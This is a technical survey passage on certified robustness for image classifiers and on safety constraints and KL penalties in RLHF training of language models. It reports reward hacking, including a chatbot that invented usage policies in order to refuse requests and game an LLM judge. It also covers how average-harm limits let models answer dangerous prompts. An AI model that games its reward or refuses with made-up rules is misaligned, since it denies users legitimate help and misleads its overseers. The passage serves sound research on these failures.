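Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where attackers would need to make invisible changes, and didn't find a convincing one. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to evade an automatic copyright filter, because viewers don't mind the cropping. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Spammers make their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. The norm is also a poor guide to what people notice, since shifting an image by one pixel is barely visible but usually changes some pixel values a lot.

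The best MNIST defense of the time had withstood many attacks within a radius of 0.3. Changing only the background made it fail on every image, although a person could still read the digits. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused mistakes, after a median of six attempts.

Enlarging the ball would not make the formalism match the intended notion of robustness. At a radius of 0.5, the ball around every MNIST image contains the same uniform gray image, so a robust classifier would have to label that gray image as every digit at once. While the radius is small enough that the right answer never changes within the ball, the formalism is weaker than the intended notion, because a classifier can satisfy it and still fail under cropping, shifting and background changes. At larger radii, neither implies the other, because the formalism also requires the classifier to keep its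 answer when the right answer changes.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the ball is "highly limited" as a model of real threats. They argue that robustness within the ball is still necessary, though not sufficient, because a classifier without it almost certainly isn't robust against realistic attackers either. This argument is persuasive when attackers can edit pixels directly, but less so when they can only put stickers on a sign, because then they can't make most of the changes in the ball.

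It also does not settle how much accuracy the extra robustness is worth. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker can submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong, and that a defense which lowers ordinary accuracy makes this easier. Goodfellow, who also co-wrote the reply, disagrees with part of this argument in the 2018 paper itself, arguing that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison there, a defended model beats an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

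### Interval bounds on two neurons

The optimization gap arises because nobody can try every image in the ball. One approach is to attack the classifier, typically by following the gradient toward images that increase its loss. Adversarial training uses the images found this way as training examples. But a failed attack doesn't prove that the classifier is right on every image in the ball. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an eight that a network still classified correctly after a 200-step attack with 10 random restarts. An exhaustive search then found an image in the same ball that the network classified as a two.

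The other approach calculates a bound that holds for every image in the ball. Suppose a network has one input x, which is 0 for the original image and can vary from −1 to 1. It has two neurons, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x + 2), and the classifier is right whenever the margin b − a − 0.5 is positive. The true minimum of the margin is 0.5, at x = −1, so the network is robust.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates a range for each neuron and then combines the ranges. Here a lies between 0 and 1 and b lies between 1 and 3, so the margin is at least 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, which doesn't prove that the network is robust. The bound is too low because IBP combines the smallest b, at x = −1, with the largest a, at x = 1.

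A tighter convex relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. (In this literature, "relaxation" refers to the enlarged set of values that the network might produce, so the resulting test of robustness is stricter than the original.) Between −1 and 1, a is never above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and b is exactly x + 2. The margin is therefore at least

$$(x+2) - \frac{x+1}{2} - 0.5 = \frac{x}{2} + 1,$$

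which is never below 0.5. This proves that the network is robust.

Both methods are conservative approximations of robustness within the ball, since neither can certify a network that isn't robust. IBP takes much less compute, about as much as running the network twice, but its ranges widen quickly. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found that most layers of weights widen the ranges by a factor of 10 to 100.

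Certified training minimizes the loss at the bound instead of the loss on the original image, so the network can adapt to the bound. In the example, reducing the weight on a from 1 to 0.25 raises the interval bound to 1 − 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25, which is enough for a proof. Gowal and colleagues found that large networks adapt in this way too, and that IBP produced better certified networks than more sophisticated bounds did. Ordinary accuracy falls, however, because the network has to avoid combinations of neurons that IBP bounds loosely, even when they are useful.

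### The paradox of certified training

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compares five bounds by training networks with each. It measures tightness on an ordinary network by adding up the share of images each bound could certify over a range of radii. The last two columns give the share of test images each bound certified on networks trained with it, at a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

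| Bound | Tightness | Continuous | Sensitive to weights | MNIST certified | CIFAR-10 certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | no | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | no | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | yes | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | yes | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | yes | 70.2% | out of memory |

The loosest bound gave the best result on both, and on all but one of the other tests, where CROWN-IBP (R) was better by 0.7 percentage points.

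hBox is provably tighter than IBP, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network. A perfect optimizer would therefore do at least as well with hBox as with IBP, so hBox's deficit of three points on MNIST must come from the optimizer. For most of the other pairs, tightness is only an observed tendency, so this argument doesn't strictly apply.

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss surface, the loss as a function of the network's weights. The first is discontinuity. An example is the output max(0, x + w) + 1, where x again lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight. For w between −1 and 1 the true minimum is 1, which IBP computes correctly. CROWN bounds the neuron from below in one of two ways, depending on w. When w is zero or slightly negative, its lower bound on the output is 1. When w is slightly positive, the bound is w, so it drops abruptly from 1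 to almost 0 as w rises past zero, and the gradient does not reflect this drop.

The second is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bound is as a function of the first layer's weights. With IBP, the bound is made of straight pieces. With DeepZ and CROWN, it can be a ratio of polynomials of very high degree, up to 60,000 for a network with three layers of weights and 100 neurons per layer. Such a bound can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

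One experiment separates the effect of jumps from that of tightness. Jovanović and colleagues made IBP looser by moving each end of every interval outward by 2 before each max(0, ·) step, and certified 73.4% of MNIST images. They then let this distance vary between 0 and 2 with sudden jumps, which makes the bound tighter but discontinuous. With one jump per unit, the certified share rose to 78.3%. With 1,000 jumps per unit, it fell to 11.3%, about the share a classifier would get by giving every image the same answer.

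### Smoothing the loss surface

If roughness makes the tighter bounds work worse in training, smoothing the loss surface should help. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replaced the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over small random changes to the weights. They proved that the averaged loss has no jumps, under a mild condition on how fast the original loss grows. Unlike Jovanović and colleagues, they checked every network with the same strong verifier, whichever bound they had used to train it. The table gives the certified share for a small network.

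| Data and radius | IBP | IBP, smoothed | CROWN | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 87.0% | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 74.0% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 34.1% | 36.7% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 21.8% | 23.0% | 22.2% |

With smoothing, CROWN beat IBP in all four cases, as theory predicts for a perfect optimizer. This is good evidence that researchers had been getting better results from IBP because it is easier to optimize. But IBP without smoothing still did best at the two larger radii, and smoothing made CROWN slightly worse at 8/255, so roughness may not fully explain IBP's advantage.

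The smoothing in the table is slow because it estimates each gradient from 256 random changes to the weights. A faster version, which averages the gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the network, worked on somewhat larger networks. On one of these, it certified 59.3% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, compared with 56.4% for a leading IBP-based method. It could not be used on the still larger network that most researchers use for comparisons, because CROWN itself takes too much computation.

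### Training on one definition and verifying another

Most recent methods keep IBP but give up the guarantee during training. SABR, a method from Müller and colleagues, attacks the network first, then applies IBP only to a small box around the image the attack finds. In the two-neuron example, suppose the attack finds x = −1 and the box is a fifth as wide as the full range, from −1 to −0.6. Then a is 0, b is at least 1, and the bound on the margin is 0.5, which is the true minimum. But an attack that starts at x = 0.5 stays there, because the margin is flat for positive x. The box then runs from 0.3 to 0.7, and the bound is 2.3 − 0.7 − 0.5 = 1.1, more than twice the true minimum. Training on this bound therefore guarantees nothing about the full ball.

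De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, use an even simpler mixture:

$$(1-\alpha)\times \text{loss on the attacked image} \;+\; \alpha \times \text{loss at the IBP bound}.$$

The method, which they call MTL-IBP, is adversarial training at α = 0 and ordinary IBP training at α = 1. They found that choosing α to bring the mixture closer to the true worst-case loss didn't necessarily produce a better network. The fairness surrogate in SearchFair didn't have to closely approximate the true fairness measure either.

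A separate check after training makes this safe. To check a ball, a complete verifier splits the problem into cases, for example by whether a particular neuron is zero or positive, and calculates tight bounds for each until it finds a proof or a counterexample. If it runs out of time, researchers count the image as not certified. Gowal and colleagues already used a complete verifier in 2018, with a limit of ten minutes per image before falling back on a bound that takes less computation. A bad training objective can therefore lower the share of images certified, but it can't make the verifier certify an image that fails the strict definition.

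The training objective still determines whether a proof is feasible. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, used adversarially trained networks as teachers for networks that they wanted to certify. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions while also minimizing the IBP loss. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the two compare as follows:

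| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unaltered images | 88.7% | 79.2% |
| Correct under a strong set of attacks | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| Certified | about 0% | 65.1% |

The teacher scores higher on every test that doesn't require a proof. Its certified share is estimated from the first ten images, and the verifier couldn't certify any of them within 1,000 seconds per image. The teacher may well be robust on many of them, but nobody can prove it in a reasonable time. An operator who chooses the student gives up about four points of measured robustness and more than nine points of ordinary accuracy. In return, the operator can be certain that no attack within the ball will succeed on the certified images.

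That certainty covers only the images the verifier has checked. The 65.1% is a share of test images, so it only estimates how likely the verifier is to find a proof for a new photograph. The operator has to run the verifier on that photograph to get a proof.

### Progress up to 2026

Melis and colleagues compare their method, AD-CERT, with earlier ones. Each cell lists the accuracy on unaltered images, then the share of images certified as robust. TinyImageNet is a harder set of photographs with 200 classes.

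| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 26.8% / 19.8% |
| SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% | 52.7% / 35.3% | 30.6% / 21.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 36.0% / 27.7% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |
| SORTNET | 67.7% / 56.9% | 54.8% / 40.4% | 25.7% / 18.2% |

Mixing attacks with IBP has clearly helped at small radii, but at 8/255 it has hardly raised the certified share, which was already 32.0% for Gowal and colleagues' IBP network in 2018. SORTNET does better at that radius by changing the network instead of the training objective. None of its scores can change by more than the largest change to a pixel value, so a prediction is provably robust if its score exceeds every other class's score by more than twice the radius.

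The small differences between the newer methods may not mean much. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned four methods with the same search procedure and found that researchers had often tuned the older ones badly. At 8/255, each of the four, including IBP, gave the best available trade-off for some balance of ordinary accuracy and certified share. On TinyImageNet, retuning improved MTL-IBP by about two percentage points on both measures, which is more than AD-CERT's lead in certified share over the MTL-IBP result in the table.

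Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly choose settings using the same test images they report results on. When Kaulen's team chose settings on separate CIFAR-10 images, every method did worse. The proofs for individual test images remain valid, but the share of test images certified overstates how often a proof would succeed on new ones.

Strict checking also takes a long time. Verifying the SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 227 hours and left the set of best trade-offs unchanged, so Kaulen and colleagues recommend designing training methods that produce networks that can be verified quickly.

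## Limits on average harm in language model training

A verifier can prove that an image classifier gives the right label to every image within a fixed distance of a given one, because that requirement can be written as a formula. Nobody has a formula for harmful text, so researchers who want a safe chatbot train a second model to score its answers for harm. The best-known method then limits the average harm score.

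Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to adapt language models to people's wishes. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to score the preferred responses higher, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. If one score covers both helpfulness and safety, it also determines which takes priority when they conflict, for example when someone asks how to become a serial killer.

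*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately on each. They also labeled each response safe or unsafe, where safe meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a cost model C to give harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

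### From every response to the average

Dai and colleagues first wrote the problem with a limit on every response y to every prompt x:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x,y)\le 0 \ \text{ for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

They then remarked that guaranteeing this is "not straightforward using RL methods" and replaced the limit with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0,$$

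where the average runs over prompts and responses, and d is a margin that the developer chooses. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the new limit. Few researchers have documented such a change so openly, with the strict requirement, the reason for dropping it and the convenient replacement all on one page.

When the margin d is 0, the limit on average harm is weaker than the original limit on each response. When d is positive, neither limit implies the other. For example, if every response has a harm score of −1, the model meets the original limit of 0 but fails an average limit of −10.

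Another problem with the original limit, which Dai and colleagues don't mention, is that training can't reduce the probability of a harmful response to exactly zero. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, so every possible response has a positive probability. Only the software that samples from the model can reduce that probability to zero, by discarding some tokens or whole responses.

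### How many harmless answers offset a dangerous one

In the earlier robot examples, costs were never negative, so safe runs could lower the average but not cancel the harm from a bad run. In Safe RLHF, harmless responses have negative costs, so they can cancel the harm from bad ones. If costs could not go below zero, a limit of zero on the average cost would be as strict as the limit on every response.

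Suppose harmless answers score −5, dangerous ones score 20, and the margin is zero. Four harmless answers then offset one dangerous answer, so a fifth of all answers can be dangerous. The table shows how this share depends on the scores and the margin.

| Harmless answer | Dangerous answer | Margin d | Largest share of dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| −5 | 20 | 4 | 4% |
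| −10 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| −5 | 5 | 4 | 10% |

Dai and colleagues meant the margin to control the probability of a harmful response, but it does so only if the scores stay the same. In the third row, the model has learned to write harmless answers that the cost model scores as even safer, perhaps by adding warnings, and this offsets five times as many dangerous answers in the average.

Averaging over prompts allows another kind of offset. Suppose 5% of prompts ask for dangerous help and the model always complies, with a harm score of 15, while its answers to ordinary prompts score −1. The average is −0.2, so the model meets the limit even though it fails on every dangerous prompt. If dangerous prompts rise to 10% after release, the average becomes 0.6 without any change in the model.

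A separate limit on the average for each prompt would prevent this, but the model could still comply with a dangerous request some of the time. If it refuses two thirds of the time, with a harm score of −4, and complies otherwise, with a harm score of 8, its average for that prompt is zero. A user who asks three times then has a 70% chance of getting the dangerous answer at least once.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this offsetting "safety compensation" and gives evidence of it. In the last training steps, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under the paper's proposed alternative, which penalizes each unsafe response.

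The original results were much better. In 2023, Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, with three rounds of Safe RLHF. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of its responses harmful before training and 2.45% after. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. With GPT-4 as the judge, the first round of Safe RLHF gave a better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than any of seven fixed penalty weights. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find new prompts on which it failed, so better data may explain part of the improvement. The 2.45% is a share of harmful responses, which is close to what the original limit restricted. As with the humanoid robot, the average worked well as a training signal even though it guaranteed little.

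### A more reliable estimate of the average

A model can also appear to meet an average limit by luck, because developers have to estimate the average from samples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces HC-RLHF to address this. The method trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which applies to the average harm score plus a multiple of the standard deviation. A statistical test on prompts kept out of training then gives an upper bound on the true average. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model, and the developer can fall back on the old one.

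The probability that HC-RLHF returns a model whose true average harm exceeds the limit is provably at most δ, which the developer chooses. The proof assumes that the sample average is normally distributed and that users send the same mix of prompts after release. In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and δ = 10%, no returned model exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 trials would be about 4%, so the result supports the guarantee, but only narrowly. With a larger model, trained once at each of five limits from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met all five limits and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

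The guarantee covers only the average. Suppose the test uses 4,000 responses, of which 200 score 20 and the rest score −2. The average is −0.9 and the 90% upper bound is about −0.8, so the model passes a limit of zero, although one response in 20 is dangerous. Testing more responses would only make the developer more certain of the average.

### Limits on each response

Rectified policy optimization, the 2024 alternative, replaces the cost with max(0, C), so harmless answers can no longer offset harmful ones. The average of max(0, C) is zero only if the model has zero probability of giving a response with a positive cost. A limit on this average can therefore express the original requirement exactly, and ordinary reinforcement learning can estimate the average. The chance constraint in the section on average limits became an average in a similar way.

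Requiring the average of max(0, C) to be zero, where a positive C is a violation, moves the difficulty to the multiplier. The average cannot fall below zero, so no policy has the slack that Slater's condition requires. With the usual update, the multiplier rises after every violation and never comes down. A language model always has some chance of a violation, so in practice the developer stops raising the multiplier at some finite value and accepts a little harm.

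Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, meet the same difficulty in a method that learns directly from pairs of responses, without a reward or cost model. They also start from a limit on every response, and subtract a penalty K from the reward of each response labeled unsafe. In the best policy for this objective, the probability of a response is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{original}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y) - K\cdot \text{unsafe}(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

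where unsafe is 1 or 0 and a smaller β lets the model move further from the original. The policy meets the limit only as K goes to infinity. With β = 0.1 and K = 0.5, the penalty makes an unsafe response about 150 times less likely relative to a safe one. But if the unsafe response is also 0.5 more rewarding, the two effects cancel.

A very large penalty K makes training numerically unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues change the data and use a moderate K. They swap the preference labels when people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, and they drop pairs in which both responses are unsafe. Swapping the labels gives the same order of preference as a very large penalty would, but not the same strength. If all the recorded responses to a prompt are unsafe, the model learns nothing from that prompt about refusing, because every pair is dropped.

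Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, rejected a limit on every response because they expected it to lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". Their method instead applies a penalty with a fixed weight to the amount by which the average cost exceeds its limit, which is the classical exact penalty. According to their theorem, the average exceeds the limit by at most ε if the penalty weight is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. The weight has to be twice that, since breaking the limit can raise the reward by up to $2R_{\max}$. They trained with a moderate weight chosen by experiment, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the models they tested.

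Their cost model does more than their penalty to prevent harmless answers from offsetting harmful ones. Its scores lie between 0 and 1, so a harmless answer can't score below zero. If the average is at most 0.05, no more than 10% of responses can score above 0.5, whatever the other scores are. When most scores are near 0 or 1, the average is close to the share of unsafe responses, and the limit works much like a chance constraint. It also shares a chance constraint's weakness, which is that it may barely distinguish severe harm from mild harm. Instructions for a bomb can't score above 1, and an offensive joke may score almost as high.

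### Comparing the whole distribution of costs

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue for comparing all the new model's costs with those of the model before training (the reference). Their requirement, first-order stochastic dominance, is that when both sets of costs are sorted, the new model's cost is no higher at any rank. This rules out a model that lowers the average cost but has higher costs in the worst cases. They propose a method called RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance).

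But RAD enforces a different requirement. If Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, it requires

$$\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\ Q_{\text{reference}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa .$$

This adds up the gaps at the ranks where the new model is better and ignores the ranks where it is worse. Suppose each model has four equally likely responses:

| Rank | Reference cost | New cost | Gap in the new model's favor | Gap against it |
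|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The new model's worst response is far worse than before and its average cost hasn't changed, yet it passes with κ = 1.5. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the sum of favorable gaps "does not by itself certify" dominance. Their guarantee of lower risk also requires the unfavorable gaps to vanish. They say these typically approach zero near the end of training, but they report only the difference between the two sums, which doesn't show whether the unfavorable sum is small.

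With equal weight on every rank, RAD's requirement is weaker than the average limit it was meant to improve on. The fall in average cost equals the favorable gaps minus the unfavorable ones, so it can't exceed the favorable gaps. Any model that lowers the average by κ therefore satisfies RAD, but the model in the table satisfies RAD without lowering the average. Requiring dominance would mean limiting the sum of the unfavorable gaps to zero. The same algorithm could estimate that sum, so ease of computation doesn't seem to explain the choice.

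Other versions of RAD give more weight to the high-cost ranks. The CVaR version counts only the worst 10% of responses. A version that counted only the worst quarter would reject the new model in the table, because the only difference left is the one where the new model does worse. But the flaw remains within the tail, where several small improvements can still offset one disaster.

Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD on a model with 3 billion parameters. They set κ = 10 for RAD and a matching average limit of −10 for Safe RLHF. The table shows the share of responses that the cost model scored as safe. It also shows how RAD compared with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests for harmful help, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The figures are averages over three training runs.

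| Method | Safe responses | HarmBench: less harmful than Safe RLHF | Tie | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | | | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% (± 5) | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| RAD, VaR weights | 88% (± 10) | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% (± 0) | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% (± 1) | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

The version with equal weights was no safer than Safe RLHF. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but, as expected, a lower cost in the worst 10% of responses. These results support giving the tail more weight, but they provide little evidence about dominance, which RAD never imposed.

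### Choosing among finished responses

A later paper, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), returned to a limit on average cost. Its method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged. It samples several responses to a prompt and picks the one with the highest R − λC. If the objective also penalizes drift from the original model, the problem reduces to finding one number, λ. The average cost of the ideal policy never rises as λ increases, so a binary search finds the right value. Chittepu and colleagues call this monotonicity "the key computational advantage". Three of the four researchers had argued in the RAD paper that averages were inadequate, which suggests that researchers are strongly drawn to a convenient formalism.

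But ease of optimization is a poor reason to limit only the average at this stage. Suppose the model has written three candidates:

| Candidate | Reward | Cost | R − 0.8C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 4.0 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 5.2 |
| C | 3 | −2 | 4.6 |

With λ = 0.8, LARA picks B, which the cost model scores as harmful. The software could just as easily discard A and B because their costs are positive and return C, or refuse if no candidate were left. That would enforce the original limit on every response without any training. The better argument for using the average here is that a strict filter would also discard good answers that the cost model wrongly scores as harmful.

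*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) aims for safety with probability one when the model generates text. It treats writing a response as a constrained Markov decision process with separate task and safety costs, and cites Sauté RL for this formulation.

### The cost model is a surrogate too

All of these methods except BSO, which uses safety labels directly, limit the output of a learned cost model. Even a perfect optimizer with a limit on every response would guarantee only that the cost model rates every response as safe. On test data, Dai and colleagues' cost models identified the more harmful of two responses 70% to 76% of the time. They correctly classified 96% of responses as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85% in later rounds. The people who supplied the judgments had an agreement rate of only 67% on safety, so only some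 of the error comes from the modeling.

The zero point can be arbitrary as well. Dai and colleagues included the safety labels in training so that zero would separate safe from unsafe. HC-RLHF dropped the labels and used comparisons alone. A comparison depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 3 and 1 fit the data exactly as well as −7 and −9. Subtracting 10 from every score would leave the cost model's training loss unchanged and make every chatbot look 10 points safer. HC-RLHF's guarantee that the average score is below zero therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm, even though it is valid for the score. RAD is less exposed to this problem because it compares the new model with the reference, so a constant added to every score cancels out.

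Pandit and colleagues instead trained their cost model only on labels, using 2,500 prompt-response pairs. They argue that comparisons force the model to rate one of two harmless answers as worse, and that comparisons outnumber labels, since five responses have five labels but form ten pairs. This argument doesn't quite fit the loss Dai and colleagues describe, which also includes the labels of both responses in every pair. For example, scores of −3, −2 and −1 for three harmless answers would satisfy all the comparisons and labels.

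Their examples are more persuasive. In one, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the chatbot answers that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model scores the answer 0.80, on the unsafe side, while their cost model scores it 0.05. On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmless prompts containing alarming words with harmful ones, their cost model scored between 0.91 and 0.96, close to human judges, while the Safe RLHF cost model scored between 0.07 and 0.32. Those low scores are hard to reconcile with the Safe RLHF model's roughly 85% accuracy in the original tests. It may perform poorly on unfamiliar prompts, or the two groups may have interpreted its scores differently.

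Even a limit on average harm is too strict when the cost model flags harmless answers. Of 1,000 responses from the chatbot that Pandit and colleagues trained, the Safe RLHF cost model accepted 230 as safe and the new cost model accepted 898. Human experts agreed with about 94% of each model's acceptances. The older model's acceptances were thus about as reliable, but it rejected hundreds of answers that the experts considered safe.

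The choice of cost model also affects how to read the results. On 120 prompts designed to get around safety training, Pandit and colleagues' chatbot gave 14 unsafe responses and Safe RLHF's gave 98, but these ratings came from the cost model used to train their own chatbot. Human judges found a smaller difference. They judged the new chatbot's response less harmful on 677 of 1,172 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 455. The new chatbot had both a different cost model and a different objective, so this comparison can't show which of them helped.

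One way to allow for errors in the cost model is to train against the worst of many possible objectives. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, where they consider all objectives within a chosen distance of the estimated one and include language model safety as a test case. If the true measure of harm lies within that distance, the true harm is no greater than the worst case. Choosing the distance still requires some idea of how wrong the cost model might be.

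### Whether companies train deployed models this way

Researchers still use the average limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to models that handle images as well as text. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives convergence proofs for conversations that can continue indefinitely. But the experiments described above used open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and none involved a commercial chatbot.

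There is very little public evidence that any company trains its deployed models under an explicit limit on average harm. Dai and colleagues cite reports from OpenAI and Anthropic as showing that both companies included safety-related prompts in RLHF, but a company can do that without limiting average harm. The HC-RLHF paper gives conflicting descriptions of how Meta trained Llama 2, its 2023 model. One says that Meta combined two reward models heuristically, and the other says that it used the safety model as a constraint. All of this evidence concerns models from 2023 or earlier, and companies may train their current models quite differently.

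A company that adds a safety score to a helpfulness score and maximizes the total is maximizing an average over prompts and responses, so enough good answers to ordinary questions can make up for a dangerous one.

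## Divergence penalties as a guard against reward hacking

Developers may limit average harm, as in Safe RLHF, or simply maximize a learned reward, but in both cases the scores come from models that make mistakes. Reward hacking is specification gaming with a flawed reward, where the model scores well without doing what the designer wanted. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot on scores from another language model. The chatbot learned to refuse requests by citing a usage policy it had invented to fit the request, and to add a note calling the refusal appropriate. It beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative writing part of a popular benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

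The usual guard against reward hacking is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the same model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is meant to keep the model close to behavior that people already know to be acceptable. The reward model was also trained on roughly similar responses, so its scores should be more reliable for them.

Developers usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π is the trained model and π₀ the reference model, the divergence for a prompt x is

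$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} .$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero only if the trained model gives every response the same probability as the reference model does. If the reference model gives two responses equally often and the trained model gives the first one 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.37. Training maximizes the average reward minus the divergence multiplied by a weight β. Developers can fix β or, much as with a Lagrange multiplier, adjust it to keep the divergence near a target.

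### Why KL is convenient

A language model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so each token can have its own small penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the penalty at token t as approximately

$$\beta\,\big(\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before t. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.6, the reference model gives it 0.3 and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.07. Both models output these probabilities anyway, so the developer only has to run the reference model on each response, without any new labels or training.

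*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes this kind of penalty as "easy to calculate and optimize" but proposes a replacement for it.

The divergence estimate can still go wrong. Many programs calculate it for each sampled token as x − log x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the trained model's. If those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.0001, x is 1,000, and this one token gets a disproportionate weight of about 1,000 in the update to the trained model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model, attributes unstable training to such tokens. The model's developers corrected the estimate by multiplying it by the trained model's current probability for the token, divided by its probability when the token was sampled.

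### How a small divergence can hide a large error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the KL guard can work when large reward errors are rare enough but can fail completely otherwise. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. The result depends on the tail of X, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Heavy-tailed distributions, such as power laws, fall off more slowly than any exponential function, while a normal distribution has light tails.

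Suppose errors above 1,000,000 have a probability of one in 10¹² under the reference model, and the trained model produces such outputs once in 1,000 responses. This raises the average reward by about 1,000. If q is the old probability and α the new one, the divergence is approximately

$$\alpha \log\frac{\alpha}{q} = 0.001 \times \ln(10^9) \approx 0.02 .$$

Even with a penalty weight of 1,000, the model loses only 20 points for a gain of 1,000. The penalty is small because the divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more common the output has become. If the output becomes a billion times as common, the logarithm multiplies α by only about 21.

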